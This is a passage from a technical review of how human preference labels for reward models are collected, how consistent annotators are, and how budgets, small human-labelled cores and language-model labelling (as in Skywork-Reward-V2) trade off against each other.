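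The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people. The researchers judged only three of the pairs to be equivalent. In one of the other four, the first prompt asks how a school records grades, and the second asks what personal details the school keeps. Annotators rated the second prompt 23 points more harmful on average, and the researchers had expected it to be rated higher. Going by the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies" are expected differences of this kind.

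A robustness check in the same paper gives a PRISM rate of 55% (24,138 of 43,933 pairs). This larger pool apparently matches prompts but not responses. PRISM has 8,011 conversations, and four responses to each opening prompt would give about 48,000 pairs of different answers to the same question. Most of the 43,933 pairs are probably of this kind, so the 55% is weak evidence about consistency.

### The 44 exact repeats

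In their strictest comparison, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the same annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart to an identical prompt and response from the same model. They classed 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, 4 (9%) as measurement artefacts and 1 (2%) as a genuine but unsettled preference.

One annotator scored the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers called this a non-attitude. Another annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference, since the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. The artefacts included a response that only repeated the prompt, which received 47 once and 1 another time.

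The 57% is a share of cases selected for being inconsistent, not of all PRISM's labels. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that, because of this selection, they cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are.

Their classification also didn't follow the tests in the table. All 44 cases failed the same test, a repeat with identical wording, and failing it is supposed to indicate a non-attitude. The researchers separated them by reading the exchanges and judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 subjective, value-laden or creative ones. The paper presents this pattern as evidence for the categories, but the coding rules nearly guarantee it.

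Some of the swings may instead come from PRISM's interface, where annotators scored the opening responses side by side on a slider that hid the number. A plain greeting might reasonably score 100 next to three broken replies and 10 next to three warmer ones. Scores from different screens are also a poor guide to the stability of preference labels, because an annotator who scores every response on a screen 30 points lower than last time changes none of the preference pairs that a reward model would train on.

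### The same request in different words

Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings within three PluriHarms pairs that they considered equivalent. In the 281 comparisons, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time.

| Subject of both prompts | Average rating, version A | Average rating, version B | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
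| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the decision is open to question. One Goldman Sachs prompt is about senior executives in general and the other is about the chief executive, so they are different questions, though equally harmless. In the paper's most striking case, one annotator rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. But annotators as a group rated version B 15 points lower, perhaps because it mentions maximising power output while version A mentions ignoring alarms.

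The app prompts are better evidence of unsettled judgments. Their average ratings are almost the same, yet more than a fifth of annotators changed their rating by over 30 points. In a separate survey, two of 15 people gave ratings at least 15 points apart to reworded prompts, but that sample is too small to add much evidence.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that averaging over more annotators would not remove these effects, because they follow surface features of the text and so aren't random. This is their answer to the objection that reward models already allow for noise, which averages out over many labels. They accept that a richer noise model could include such effects once researchers know what they are. In the table, the swings on the app prompts cancel out across annotators, as ordinary noise would, but those on the reactor prompts leave a 15-point gap.

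Inattention is another possible explanation. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks, and that the rest could tell clearly harmful prompts from harmless ones. This makes constant carelessness unlikely, but someone rating 150 prompts can pass every check and still misread one, which is enough to produce a 100-point swing.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) has more direct evidence, from records of how people read two responses before choosing between them. Annotators who agreed with each other were more likely to have re-read the text, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the responses at least twice, which the paper interprets as indecision. So at least some disagreement seems to come from people who are paying attention but can't decide.

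### Removing inconsistent annotators

To see whether inconsistency affects the combined labels, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each PluriHarms annotator an inconsistency ratio. For a theme such as self-harm or privacy, the ratio is

(variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme) / (variance expected in a random set of their ratings of the same size).

A ratio near 1 means an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across themes. The half of annotators with lower ratios rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. The researchers then drew five annotators at a time and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50 for harm.

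According to the main text, filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%) flipped when only the more consistent half of annotators voted, and 11 more flipped when only the less consistent half voted. The 18.6% seems to combine both sets of flips, so removing inconsistent annotators flipped closer to 11% of the labels.

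The ratio is also a doubtful measure of inconsistency. Suppose someone rates five self-harm prompts 5, 30, 50, 80 and 95 because the prompts range from prevention advice to instructions. This annotator would have a high ratio even if they gave the same ratings a week later. PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts across the whole range of harm, so such cases are probably common. Filtering by this ratio could remove people who judge case by case. It would also remove more of the lenient annotators, and anyone who treats disagreement as a difference in perspective would want to keep their views.

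Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted an annotator's ratio. In the paper's statistical model, differences between annotators account for about 11% of the remaining variance in the ratios, and differences between themes account for about half. If the ratio captures something about unsettled judgment, collectors would learn more by examining which themes they ask about than by screening annotators.

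Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on filtered labels, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one.

### Separating a person's taste from the occasion

Suppose two annotators each rate two responses from 0 to 100. The table shows their ratings and two ways a second session might go.

| Annotator and response | First session | Second session, if tastes are settled | Second session, if they are not |
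| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana, response A | 90 | 90 | 70 |
| Ana, response B | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Ben, response A | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Ben, response B | 50 | 50 | 30 |

In the first session, the average is 50. Response A averages 65 and response B averages 35, so the item moves a rating up or down by 15. Ana averages 55 and Ben 45, so the person moves it by 5. If nothing else mattered, the ratings would be 70, 40, 60 and 30. Each actual rating is 20 points away from this, so the variance of the four ratings is

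15² + 5² + 20² = 225 + 25 + 400 = 650.

The 400 is the largest part, and the first session alone doesn't show what caused it. Ana may particularly like A, which is a person-by-item effect, or she may have been in a good mood when she read it, which is an effect of the occasion. If the annotators give the same four ratings in the second session, the 400 comes from their tastes. If they give 70, 40, 60 and 30 instead, the pattern has disappeared, so it came from the occasion.

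In general,

Var(label) = V(item) + V(person) + V(person × item) + V(occasion).

A corpus in which each annotator labels an item once can be used to estimate the first two terms and the sum of the last two. Adding annotators or items makes the estimate of that sum more precise but doesn't separate its two terms. If the same people rate the same items again, half the average squared difference between their two ratings estimates V(occasion), and subtracting that from the sum gives V(person × item). PluriHarms has no repeat ratings, so it can't be used to separate the two terms.

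The same reasoning applies to choices. Suppose the two annotators who agree on 75 of 100 pairs label all the pairs again. If they disagree because their tastes differ, each will repeat all 100 choices. If each has a firm view of 50 pairs and picks arbitrarily on the rest, each will repeat about 75. But annotators who find the better response 85% of the time, and make new mistakes each time, would also repeat about 75 (0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745). Repeated labels can therefore show that people want different things, but distinguishing a missing preference from a careless mistake requires pairs with a checkable answer.

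### What happens when people choose again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, had ten participants repeat 75 real preference comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. The rate was 73.9% when the first label had been "much better" and 58.6% when it had been "slightly better". For this reason, the team tested its models only on the "much better" labels. The percentages imply 46 "much better" labels and 29 "slightly better" ones, so the difference between the two rates could easily be chance.

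A repeat rate of 68% can come from an annotator who has a preference on every pair, so it doesn't mean that a third of the labels are worthless. Leaving ties aside, an annotator with a score gap of 1.4 between the responses in every pair would choose their preferred response 80% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model, and would repeat 68% of their choices (0.8² + 0.2²). An annotator who had a firm view on 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin for the other 64% would also repeat 68%. With enough repeats, a collector could learn the first annotator's preference on every pair, but the second annotator's on only about a third of pairs. Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish the two, since both would give the same answer all three times on 52% of pairs.

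People can also change their answer for a good reason. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated their own conversations with language models and later re-rated 71 of them. Some revised a rating after running the model's code or checking its advice against another source. A test that treats every change as a sign of no settled preference would discard the better-informed rating along with the first one.

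On some questions, individual annotators are very consistent. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later showed them some pairs again in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. Yet different annotators agreed only modestly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.37 for overall similarity. Low agreement between annotators therefore doesn't prove that each of them is guessing, though people may judge similarity more consistently than they choose a favourite.

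Collectors can also look for contradictions without repeating any comparisons. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes checking whether someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A person who tosses a coin for all three pairs will produce a cycle one time in four. The paper develops the theory but doesn't test it on annotators. The method also can't be applied to PRISM's slider scores within a screen, because preferences inferred from numerical scores can't form a cycle.

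### Stable behaviour across many labels

An annotator can show a clear pattern across many labels even if single labels are unstable. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied the written explanations in VariErr NLI and Paraphrase, the two corpora in the 2025 shared task that had four annotators.

The researchers converted each label and explanation into a vector e, and the text being judged into a vector t, both of length one. They then removed the part of e that points in the direction of t,

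e − (e · t) t,

and trained a classifier to guess which of the four annotators had written the explanation. Guessing at random would be right 25% of the time. On VariErr NLI, the classifier was right 57.3% of the time from one annotation and 96.4% of the time from the average of 50. Averaging helps because the subject matter changes from item to item and largely cancels out, while an annotator's habits recur.

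Some of these habits are only matters of writing style, such as long explanations or frequent use of "might". When Chen, Hong and colleagues removed everything they could predict from such features, the annotators remained almost perfectly identifiable. But a recognisable way of explaining labels isn't a preference between responses, and nobody in the study compared two responses. The study also had only four annotators, who are much easier to tell apart than the hundreds in a typical preference corpus.

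*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) found a similar pattern in ratings alone. Participants rated emotional scenarios on 17 scales, and the researchers measured how far each person departed from the consensus on each scale. Departures in one half of a person's scenarios correlated at 0.66 with those in the other half, compared with about zero after the researchers shuffled the participants' identities. The correlation was the same after they subtracted each person's average rating, so it didn't come only from some people giving higher ratings than others.

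Annotators in PluriHarms differ from one another in stable ways. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5 one annotator's ratings of 100 prompts and asked it to predict that annotator's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.5 points on average, compared with 25.6 when it received the average ratings of all annotators instead. Some of this improvement may come from learning how strict each person is.

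These three studies did not need repeated items because each looked for tendencies that carry over from one item to another. They can therefore show that part of V(person × item) is real, but not how much of the rest comes from taste and how much from the occasion.

There is weaker evidence that such tendencies matter for preferences over longer periods. In *PRISM-X*, 530 of PRISM's annotators returned after two years to compare models without knowing which was which. A model fine-tuned on a person's own earlier labels did only marginally better than one fine-tuned on everyone's. The annotators' tastes may have changed in two years, or may never have differed much from one another.

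An annotator with stable tastes can also have no preference between the two responses in a particular pair. Someone who reliably prefers brief answers has little reason to choose between two greetings of the same length. Fifty of their labels might reveal the taste for brevity, which is what a personalised reward model needs, without showing which labels were arbitrary. To find those, a collector would have to pay the annotator to judge the same pairs again.

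## The view that a small, carefully labelled core should guide machine labels

Asking annotators to judge pairs twice makes human labels even more expensive, and most collectors already can't afford enough of them. Supporters of the fourth view would instead spend the money on having a few trained people label a small core of pairs with great care, and language models would label the rest by following those examples. They don't have to settle why ordinary annotators disagree, as long as the core is good and the models can extend it.

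*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious public attempt at this approach, made at the company Skywork AI. The team collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million, with the help of fewer than 20 trained annotators, some of whom co-wrote the paper. The pairs already had labels, many of them from language models, so the team had to decide which labels to trust. It produced 2,000 to 3,000 human labels a week, and at that pace checking all 40 million pairs by hand would have taken more than 250 years.

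### From 80,000 pairs to 26 million

People take part only in the first of the pipeline's two stages. It starts from about 80,000 pairs in an earlier Skywork corpus and has eight rounds, which together cover about a million pairs. The main steps are:

1. **Describe the pair.** Language models record the type of task, whether the preference is objective and how controversial it is. They also list the qualities a user would want and draft a guideline for judging this particular pair.
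2. **Verify by hand.** An annotator reads the pair with its description, corrects the description and picks the better response. Annotators must use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code. They may consult chatbots, but can't leave the decision to them. The results are called gold labels.
3. **Find the reward model's mistakes.** The team trains a Bradley-Terry model on machine-labelled pairs and tests it on the gold ones.
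4. **Retrieve similar pairs.** If the reward model gives the annotator's choice a probability p of 0.5 or less, the system retrieves eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. Otherwise it retrieves 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a probability of 0.6 brings in four pairs and 0.95 brings in one.
5. **Label them by machine.** For each retrieved pair, the system finds up to eight similar gold pairs and puts them in the prompt as examples. Several language models each judge the pair repeatedly, and the system combines their answers into a "silver" label for training.

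The second stage handles the tens of millions of remaining pairs without people. One filter keeps a label if the best reward model so far gives the chosen response a probability above 0.5, and sends the other pairs to the language model judges. Another filter keeps a label only if it matches the output of a second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, and that of either the judges or the first reward model.

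The paper reports that humans verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, or a couple of percent of the final pool of 26 million. Its other figures imply far fewer. At 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, nine months of work yields roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, less than half a percent of the pool. At the stated 10 to 70 cents each, those labels would have cost between $8,000 and $82,000.

### What the human labels added

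The team ran its main tests of data quality on an earlier mixture of 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not make the reward model better than one trained on the seed set, while adding curated pairs kept improving it. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the mixture, beat INF-ORM, the previous best open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters.

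The 290,000 figure is the number of pairs the new model had trained on when it overtook the old one. It is not the amount of data a developer would need to collect, because the curation pipeline had already used the human labels and several reward models to select those pairs.

A better test of the human contribution removes it. The table shows average benchmark scores after the eighth round, with and without human guidance.

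| Training data | No curation | Judges and reward model, no human guidance | With human guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels that pass the filter | 72.2 | 74.2 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels flipped | – | 74.5 | 83.0 |

Human guidance therefore added about 5 points, or 8.5 when the team also reused the rejected pairs. A separate test on the first round gave a similar ranking. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, filtering by people added 2.3, and showing the models similar gold pairs added 0.9.

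But the people had a lot of help from machines. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared three labelling methods, starting from a reward model that scored 71.0. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the score to 71.4. Adding the machine-written descriptions raised it to 72.1, and the full protocol, with search engines and chatbots, raised it to 74.2. Each method used a different set of pairs, which alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators may be chance. The experiment supports a core made by people and language models together. The protocol openly allows annotators to consult chatbots, although annotators elsewhere have lost their jobs for doing so in secret.

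The advantage over machines alone may also have shrunk. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and the team couldn't afford to run the strongest reasoning models at scale. Even so, a panel of all the judges averaged 86.0 on seven benchmarks, slightly more than the 85.8 of the reward model trained on the 26 million pairs, though the reward model is much cheaper to run.

### Whose judgments the benchmarks contain

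These averages combine very different kinds of evidence. The table compares INF-ORM with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model trained on the 26 million pairs.

| Benchmark | What decides the better response | INF-ORM | Skywork |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench | Partly automatic construction, with manual checks | 95.1 | 96.4 |
| RewardBench v2 | Varies across six categories, such as factuality and safety | 76.5 | 84.1 |
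| PPE Preference | Votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models | 64.2 | 77.3 |
| PPE Correctness | Known answers to questions and tests of code | 64.4 | 83.4 |
| RMB | Ratings by GPT-4, with human checks | 70.5 | 86.4 |
| RM-Bench | Small errors placed in otherwise similar responses | 75.4 | 92.8 |
| JudgeBench | Correct answers to hard questions | 70.2 | 80.0 |

Of these benchmarks, only PPE Preference consists of ordinary people's recorded preferences. The 13-point gain on it is the strongest evidence that the core taught something people outside the team also want. The score in the earlier tests was an average of six of these benchmarks, excluding RewardBench v2, so five-sixths of it came from other kinds of judgment.

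When Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained reward models on public corpora one at a time, 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes gave the best score on PPE Preference, 69.4. But the same votes averaged 61.7 across all seven benchmarks, while the best corpus overall averaged 69.4. A developer who selected data by the average would discard the votes that best predict other people's votes.

The Skywork model also scored lower than INF-ORM in one category of RewardBench v2, "Ties", which covers questions with several equally good answers. It scored 81.2, compared with 86.2 for INF-ORM, but did better in the other five categories. One category is weak evidence, but a corpus built around clear winners might well produce this weakness.

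### Sending the difficult pairs to people

Skywork's annotators prioritized pairs that the descriptions marked as objective and uncontroversial, and discarded any pair they couldn't decide on. Routing reverses these priorities by using a model to predict which pairs need a person and having machines label the rest.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) starts with preference labels from a language model, then uses a reward model to find pairs that the language model probably mislabelled. People label only those pairs. The method aims to match the results of full human annotation with much less work.

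Disagreement among language models could also guide the routing. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), all three doctoral students, classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 models do the same. On the seven tasks where the students agreed best, their average Krippendorff's alpha with one another was 0.61. All but the oldest model had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. Crowd annotators agreed with the students less than the models did.

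To measure how far the models split on a text, the study takes the share p of models that answer yes and computes

2p(1 − p),

which is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they divide evenly. On the same seven tasks, this averaged 0.075 where the students were unanimous and 0.250 where they split. The second figure is about what an 11–2 vote among the models would give. The models therefore tend to disagree about the same texts as people do, which is what a router needs. None of the tasks asked for a preference between two responses, so the signal may be weaker in a preference corpus.

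A router of this kind can't find pairs that every model gets wrong in the same way. Nakamura and colleagues recommend first having people label a random sample, which would catch some of those mistakes. They then send people the texts that models disagree on, mainly to find instructions that need rewriting. In one task, clearer instructions raised the students' alpha from about 0.27 to 0.64.

One annotator is not enough for a pair that divides people. If 60% of annotators would choose A and 40% would choose B, a single label has a 40% chance of recording the minority's choice as the answer. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) makes a similar point about offensive language, where controversial items often need more annotators and fewer can be enough for others. A router that accounts for differences in perspective would therefore have to choose both which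 pairs people see and how many people see each one.

### Can language models predict how people will divide?

A collector could avoid much of this cost if a language model could estimate the 60–40 split itself. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this on hate speech, emotions and the preference labels in HelpSteer2. They gave models the annotation guidelines, told them to consider why people might disagree, and asked what share of annotators would give each label.

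For each task they used 1,000 random items and 200 contested ones. An item was contested if at least two annotators disagreed with the majority and the minority made up between a third and a half of the annotators. The table shows results for HelpSteer2. Each language model row gives the best score among models of different sizes, and the last row shows a small model fine-tuned on thousands of human labels.

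| Model | Correlation with human variance, random pairs | F1 on the majority label, random pairs | Average error in the predicted share, contested pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model, answering directly | 0.183 | 0.741 | 0.240 |
| Language model, told to reason step by step | 0.230 | 0.715 | 0.180 |
| Model trained to reason on problems with checkable answers | 0.188 | 0.722 | 0.206 |
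| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.020 | 0.578 | 0.109 |

A correlation of 0.230 means that the predictions account for about 5% of the variation in disagreement across pairs. The correlation is low partly because a handful of labels per pair gives only a rough estimate of how divided people are.

The results on the contested pairs are more informative. Predicting an even split for every pair would give an error of at most 0.167, since the minority's share was never below a third. The best language model's error was higher, at 0.180. It wasn't told that the researchers had picked contested pairs, so this mostly shows that it failed to recognise them. DeBERTa's error was much lower, at 0.109, but an even-split prediction is off by only 0.10 whenever five annotators divide 3–2. DeBERTa's near-zero correlation on random pairs suggests that it had learned a typical split and couldn't distinguish contested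 pairs from others.

Increasing model size improved majority predictions in 87% of the settings tested across all five datasets, but improved the predicted shares on contested items in only 57%. Models trained to reason on checkable problems did worse than their conventional counterparts in 82% of comparisons on contested items. Ni and colleagues read 40 hate speech and emotion examples and found that in 85% of them the reasoning model focused on the guideline as if everyone would apply it the same way.

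The study found that asking a model for a percentage tracked human disagreement better than sampling ten answers in 95% of comparisons, although sampling usually predicted the majority better. Skywork's judges combine repeated samples, which suits a pipeline that picks one winner per pair but may hide disagreement. The study also found that adding five examples to the prompt made the predicted shares on HelpSteer2 worse in every comparison. This may not apply to Skywork's method, because Skywork chooses examples that are similar to the pair being judged and the study did not.

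The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and later ones may do better. But *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, describes simulating annotators with language models as "methodologically limited" and reports mixed results from adding reasoning. Imitating a particular person is also hard, since GPT-5 made errors on PluriHarms even when it had 100 of an annotator's own ratings. A model that imitates an annotator might save that person some later work, but only after they have rated many items themselves.

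### Fewer than 20 people behind 26 million labels

Skywork's corpus has more than a million kept pairs per annotator. Random errors should mostly average out at this scale, but habits the annotators share won't, and the pipeline could amplify them.

Suppose the team chooses the response with a list in 60% of pairs that are otherwise equal. A judge that is shown seven of these labelled pairs and follows the majority will choose the list 71% of the time. A reward model that learns this pattern will give the list a probability of 0.71 in every such pair. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 will then keep every label that favours a list and flag every label that favours plain prose. Real pairs differ in more ways, so the example shows only that the design can turn a slight preference into a consistent one.

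Skywork's own tests show that the judges' labels move closer to the team's. Liu, Zeng and colleagues relabelled the gold pairs using different methods and measured agreement with the original labels.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |
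| People without language model tools | 81% | 76% |

On objective pairs, higher agreement probably means better labels. On subjective ones, the guided models matched the team more closely than unaided people did, which would happen whether the models learned good judgment or the team's taste from the examples. In another test, human judges agreed with 86% of the labels that the final filter kept and 92% of those it flipped. The paper presents this as evidence that filtering reduces bias, but doesn't identify the judges, who would share the team's habits if they belonged to it.

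RM-Bench provides better evidence against the crudest kind of copying. In its hard part, the wrong response has the more attractive style. The Skywork model chose correctly 86.5% of the time, compared with 54.0% for INF-ORM, so it hadn't simply learned to reward formatting. This test can't detect a taste that affects choices only when both responses are correct.

Outsiders can also judge the results of machine labelling directly. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) spreads preference labels with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. Four people recruited on a campus compared models trained on the probe's labels with models trained on other labels, including 50,000 original ones from HH-RLHF. In one comparison, they preferred the model trained on the probe's labels to one trained on the original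 labels 76.2% of the time. But the test had 250 pairs across six comparisons, about 42 each, and four people from one campus can't represent the public.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues accept that their protocol may miss minority preferences. They also report, without giving figures, that mixing opposite preferences led reward models to learn superficial cues such as text format. This is a practical reason to remove conflicts before training a single reward model, but doing so also removes the pairs on which a different team might have chosen differently.

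A direct test would have a second team with different backgrounds label the same starting pairs, then rerun the pipeline from those labels. At Skywork's prices, another 100,000 gold labels would cost between $10,000 and $70,000, plus computing. Wherever the two finished corpora disagreed more than corpora from two runs on the same team's labels, the machine labels would depend on who labelled the core.

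## How to divide a labelling budget among annotators and items

A collector who can't pay for a second team still has to decide how to use each label. A label can add a new item to the corpus, give another opinion on an item that someone has already judged, or add to the history of an annotator whose behaviour the collector wants to learn. Some labels do two of these, as when an annotator who has judged 50 pairs judges a pair that is new to the corpus. But no label can both add an item and give a second opinion on an old one, so the collector has to decide how many labels to collect per item. The collector also has to decide, separately, how many to collect from each annotator.

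### What 3,000 labels can buy

Suppose every pair has a better response, each annotator picks it 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If three annotators vote on a pair, the majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

A budget of 3,000 labels then allows these designs, among others:

| Pairs | Labels per pair | Chance that the majority is right | Pairs labelled right | Pairs labelled wrong |
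| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 1 | 70% | 2,100 | 900 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 78.4% | 784 | 216 |
| 600 | 5 | 83.7% | 502 | 98 |

Someone building a small core of examples for machine labelling may want the 600 well-checked pairs, because the machine could copy each mistake many times. A reward model can tolerate more mistakes, because it learns from many similar pairs at once and errors on different pairs partly cancel. Single labels give it the largest surplus of right answers over wrong ones (1,200, compared with 568 and 404) and five times as many prompts as the last design. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2014 study that recommends labelling more items once each, rather than collecting several labels per item, for training data in general.

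The calculation changes if 70% of people prefer response A and 30% prefer B. A majority vote of three annotators picks B on 21.6% of such pairs, and even five votes give only a rough idea of how divided people are. Estimating the 70% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 81 labels per pair, so the whole budget would cover 37 pairs.

The 3,000 labels could come from 300 annotators who give 10 each, or from 15 who give 200 each. With an answer key, the collector could estimate an annotator's accuracy to within about 6 points from 200 labels, but only to within about 28 from 10. If five annotators judge each pair and the collector assigns them at random, any two of the 15 share about 57 pairs, whereas two annotators from the large group usually share none. But a small team can easily misrepresent the public. If 20% of people hold a minority taste, a team of 15 has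 a 17% chance of including at most one of them, while a group of 300 would include about 60.

In practice, some labels also take more time and effort to collect than others. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that Skywork's annotators took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes to label a pair. A new item needs a prompt and two responses, and a new annotator needs recruiting and perhaps training. The studies below mostly count labels and ignore these differences.

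### Labels per annotator in seven corpora

Sarumi and colleagues studied how a corpus's design affects annotator models. They used seven corpora with yes-or-no labels, none of which contains preference pairs.

| Corpus | What annotators judged | Annotators | Items | Labels per annotator | Labels per item | Krippendorff's alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoEmotions | Emotions in Reddit comments | 82 | 58,012 | 2,576 | 3.6 | 0.27 |
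| Gab Hate Corpus | Hate speech | 18 | 27,665 | 4,807 | 3.1 | 0.25 |
| Social Chemistry | Who was at fault in a Reddit story | 2,500 | 18,431 | 47 | 6.3 | 0.58 |
| MultiDomain Agreement | Offensive tweets | 819 | 10,753 | 66 | 5 | 0.36 |
| HS-Brexit | Hate speech in tweets about Brexit and immigration | 6 | 1,120 | 1,120 | 6 | 0.35 |
| ConvAbuse | Abuse of chatbots | 8 | 4,050 | 1,521 | 3 | 0.65 |
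| ArMIS | Sexism in Arabic tweets | 3 | 943 | 943 | 3 | 0.52 |

The Social Chemistry annotators are Reddit users whose published verdicts served as labels, and Sarumi and colleagues kept only the 2,500 most active.

They compared a text-only model with models that add the user token, the composite embedding, or both, and with a model that has a separate output layer for each annotator. The next table shows F1 scores on individual annotators' labels, averaged over the two possible answers.

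| Corpus | Text only | User token | Composite embedding | Composite and user token | Separate layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoEmotions | 68.6 | 70.2 | 68.2 | 70.0 | 68.3 |
| Gab Hate Corpus | 68.5 | 76.5 | 68.2 | 76.4 | 70.5 |
| Social Chemistry | 53.3 | 58.5 | 58.6 | 60.4 | 53.5 |
| MultiDomain Agreement | 73.0 | 77.7 | 73.1 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| HS-Brexit | 68.6 | 77.6 | 67.6 | 77.3 | 71.7 |
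| ConvAbuse | 85.9 | 88.5 | 85.8 | 88.6 | 82.3 |
| ArMIS | 61.7 | 62.1 | 61.4 | 62.5 | 56.6 |

The best model on every corpus includes a user token. Sarumi and colleagues had expected separate layers to perform best, since they have the most parameters for each annotator, but the user token outperformed them throughout. Some of that gap may come from the underlying networks rather than how the models represent annotators, because the separate layers were built on BERT and most of the other models on SBERT.

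On Social Chemistry, the researchers also tried describing annotators by their other writing on Reddit. Two ways of doing this scored 56.7 and 57.1, which was better than using the text alone but worse than using a user token learned from about 47 labels.

Comparing whole corpora doesn't show that collecting more labels per annotator helps. Adding the user token improved on the text-only model by 9.0 points on HS-Brexit, which has 1,120 labels per annotator, by 4.7 on MultiDomain Agreement, which has 66, and by only 1.6 on GoEmotions, which has 2,576. The corpora differ in too many other ways, so Sarumi and colleagues made smaller corpora from each one.

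They first varied the number of annotators across 1,670 trials and measured each model's relative improvement over the text-only model. They analysed 60 trials from each corpus so that the larger corpora would not dominate. In trials with 18 or fewer annotators, improvement correlated with labels per annotator (0.42), the number of items (0.18) and the number of annotators (0.16). Labels per annotator accounted for about 18% of the variation in improvement, and each of the other two for about 3%. All three correlations were statistically significant, but the trials reuse the same seven corpora, so they are less independent than a standard test assumes.

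No correlation was significant in trials with more than 18 annotators. Only GoEmotions and Social Chemistry supplied trials that large, so this is weak evidence that history stops mattering in larger groups. But the clear correlations come from groups far smaller than MultiPref's 227 annotators or PRISM's 1,500.

In another 1,260 trials, the researchers held the number of annotators fixed and varied how many labels each one gave. The number of labels per annotator had a correlation of 0.47 with improvement. On most corpora, the gains levelled off after a couple of hundred labels per annotator, which would suggest using the team of 15 in the 3,000-label example.

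A target of 200 labels per annotator would be a mistake for a preference corpus, because personal weights hardly helped Eldagla and colleagues predict choices even with a median of 225 pairs per annotator. Sarumi and colleagues used the same annotators for training and testing, so their results don't show how many people a corpus needs before a model can predict new annotators' labels.

### Agreement as a guide to the method

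Sarumi and colleagues suggest using a user token when alpha is below 0.4 and the composite embedding when it is above 0.5. They reason that past labels give each annotator's vector a better starting point when annotators agree more.

The rule matches the winner on all seven corpora, but the margins are small. On the four low-agreement corpora, the user token beats the combined model by 0.1 to 0.3 points. On ConvAbuse and ArMIS, two of the three high-agreement corpora, the combined model wins by 0.1 and 0.4. The paper gives these scores without error ranges. Even if each winner were chosen by coin toss, some agreement threshold would perfectly separate the corpora won by each method about 9% of the time.

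The best-scoring model on the high-agreement corpora uses a user token as well as the composite embedding. Without the token, the composite embedding scored below the text-only model on five of the seven corpora, including ConvAbuse and ArMIS. The results therefore support, at most, adding a composite embedding to a user token rather than replacing the token with one.

Social Chemistry is the exception, with a margin of 1.9 points. However, it has the most annotators and the fewest labels per annotator, so scarcity could explain the result just as well as agreement. A vector that starts from an annotator's past labels has less to learn than one that starts from random numbers. Sarumi and colleagues checked this and found that improvement depended on labels per annotator slightly more for the user token (0.40) than for the composite embedding (0.35). They call for further work. For now, a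 collector with few labels per person has more reason to try the combined model than a collector whose annotators agree.

### Predicting individuals and predicting the majority

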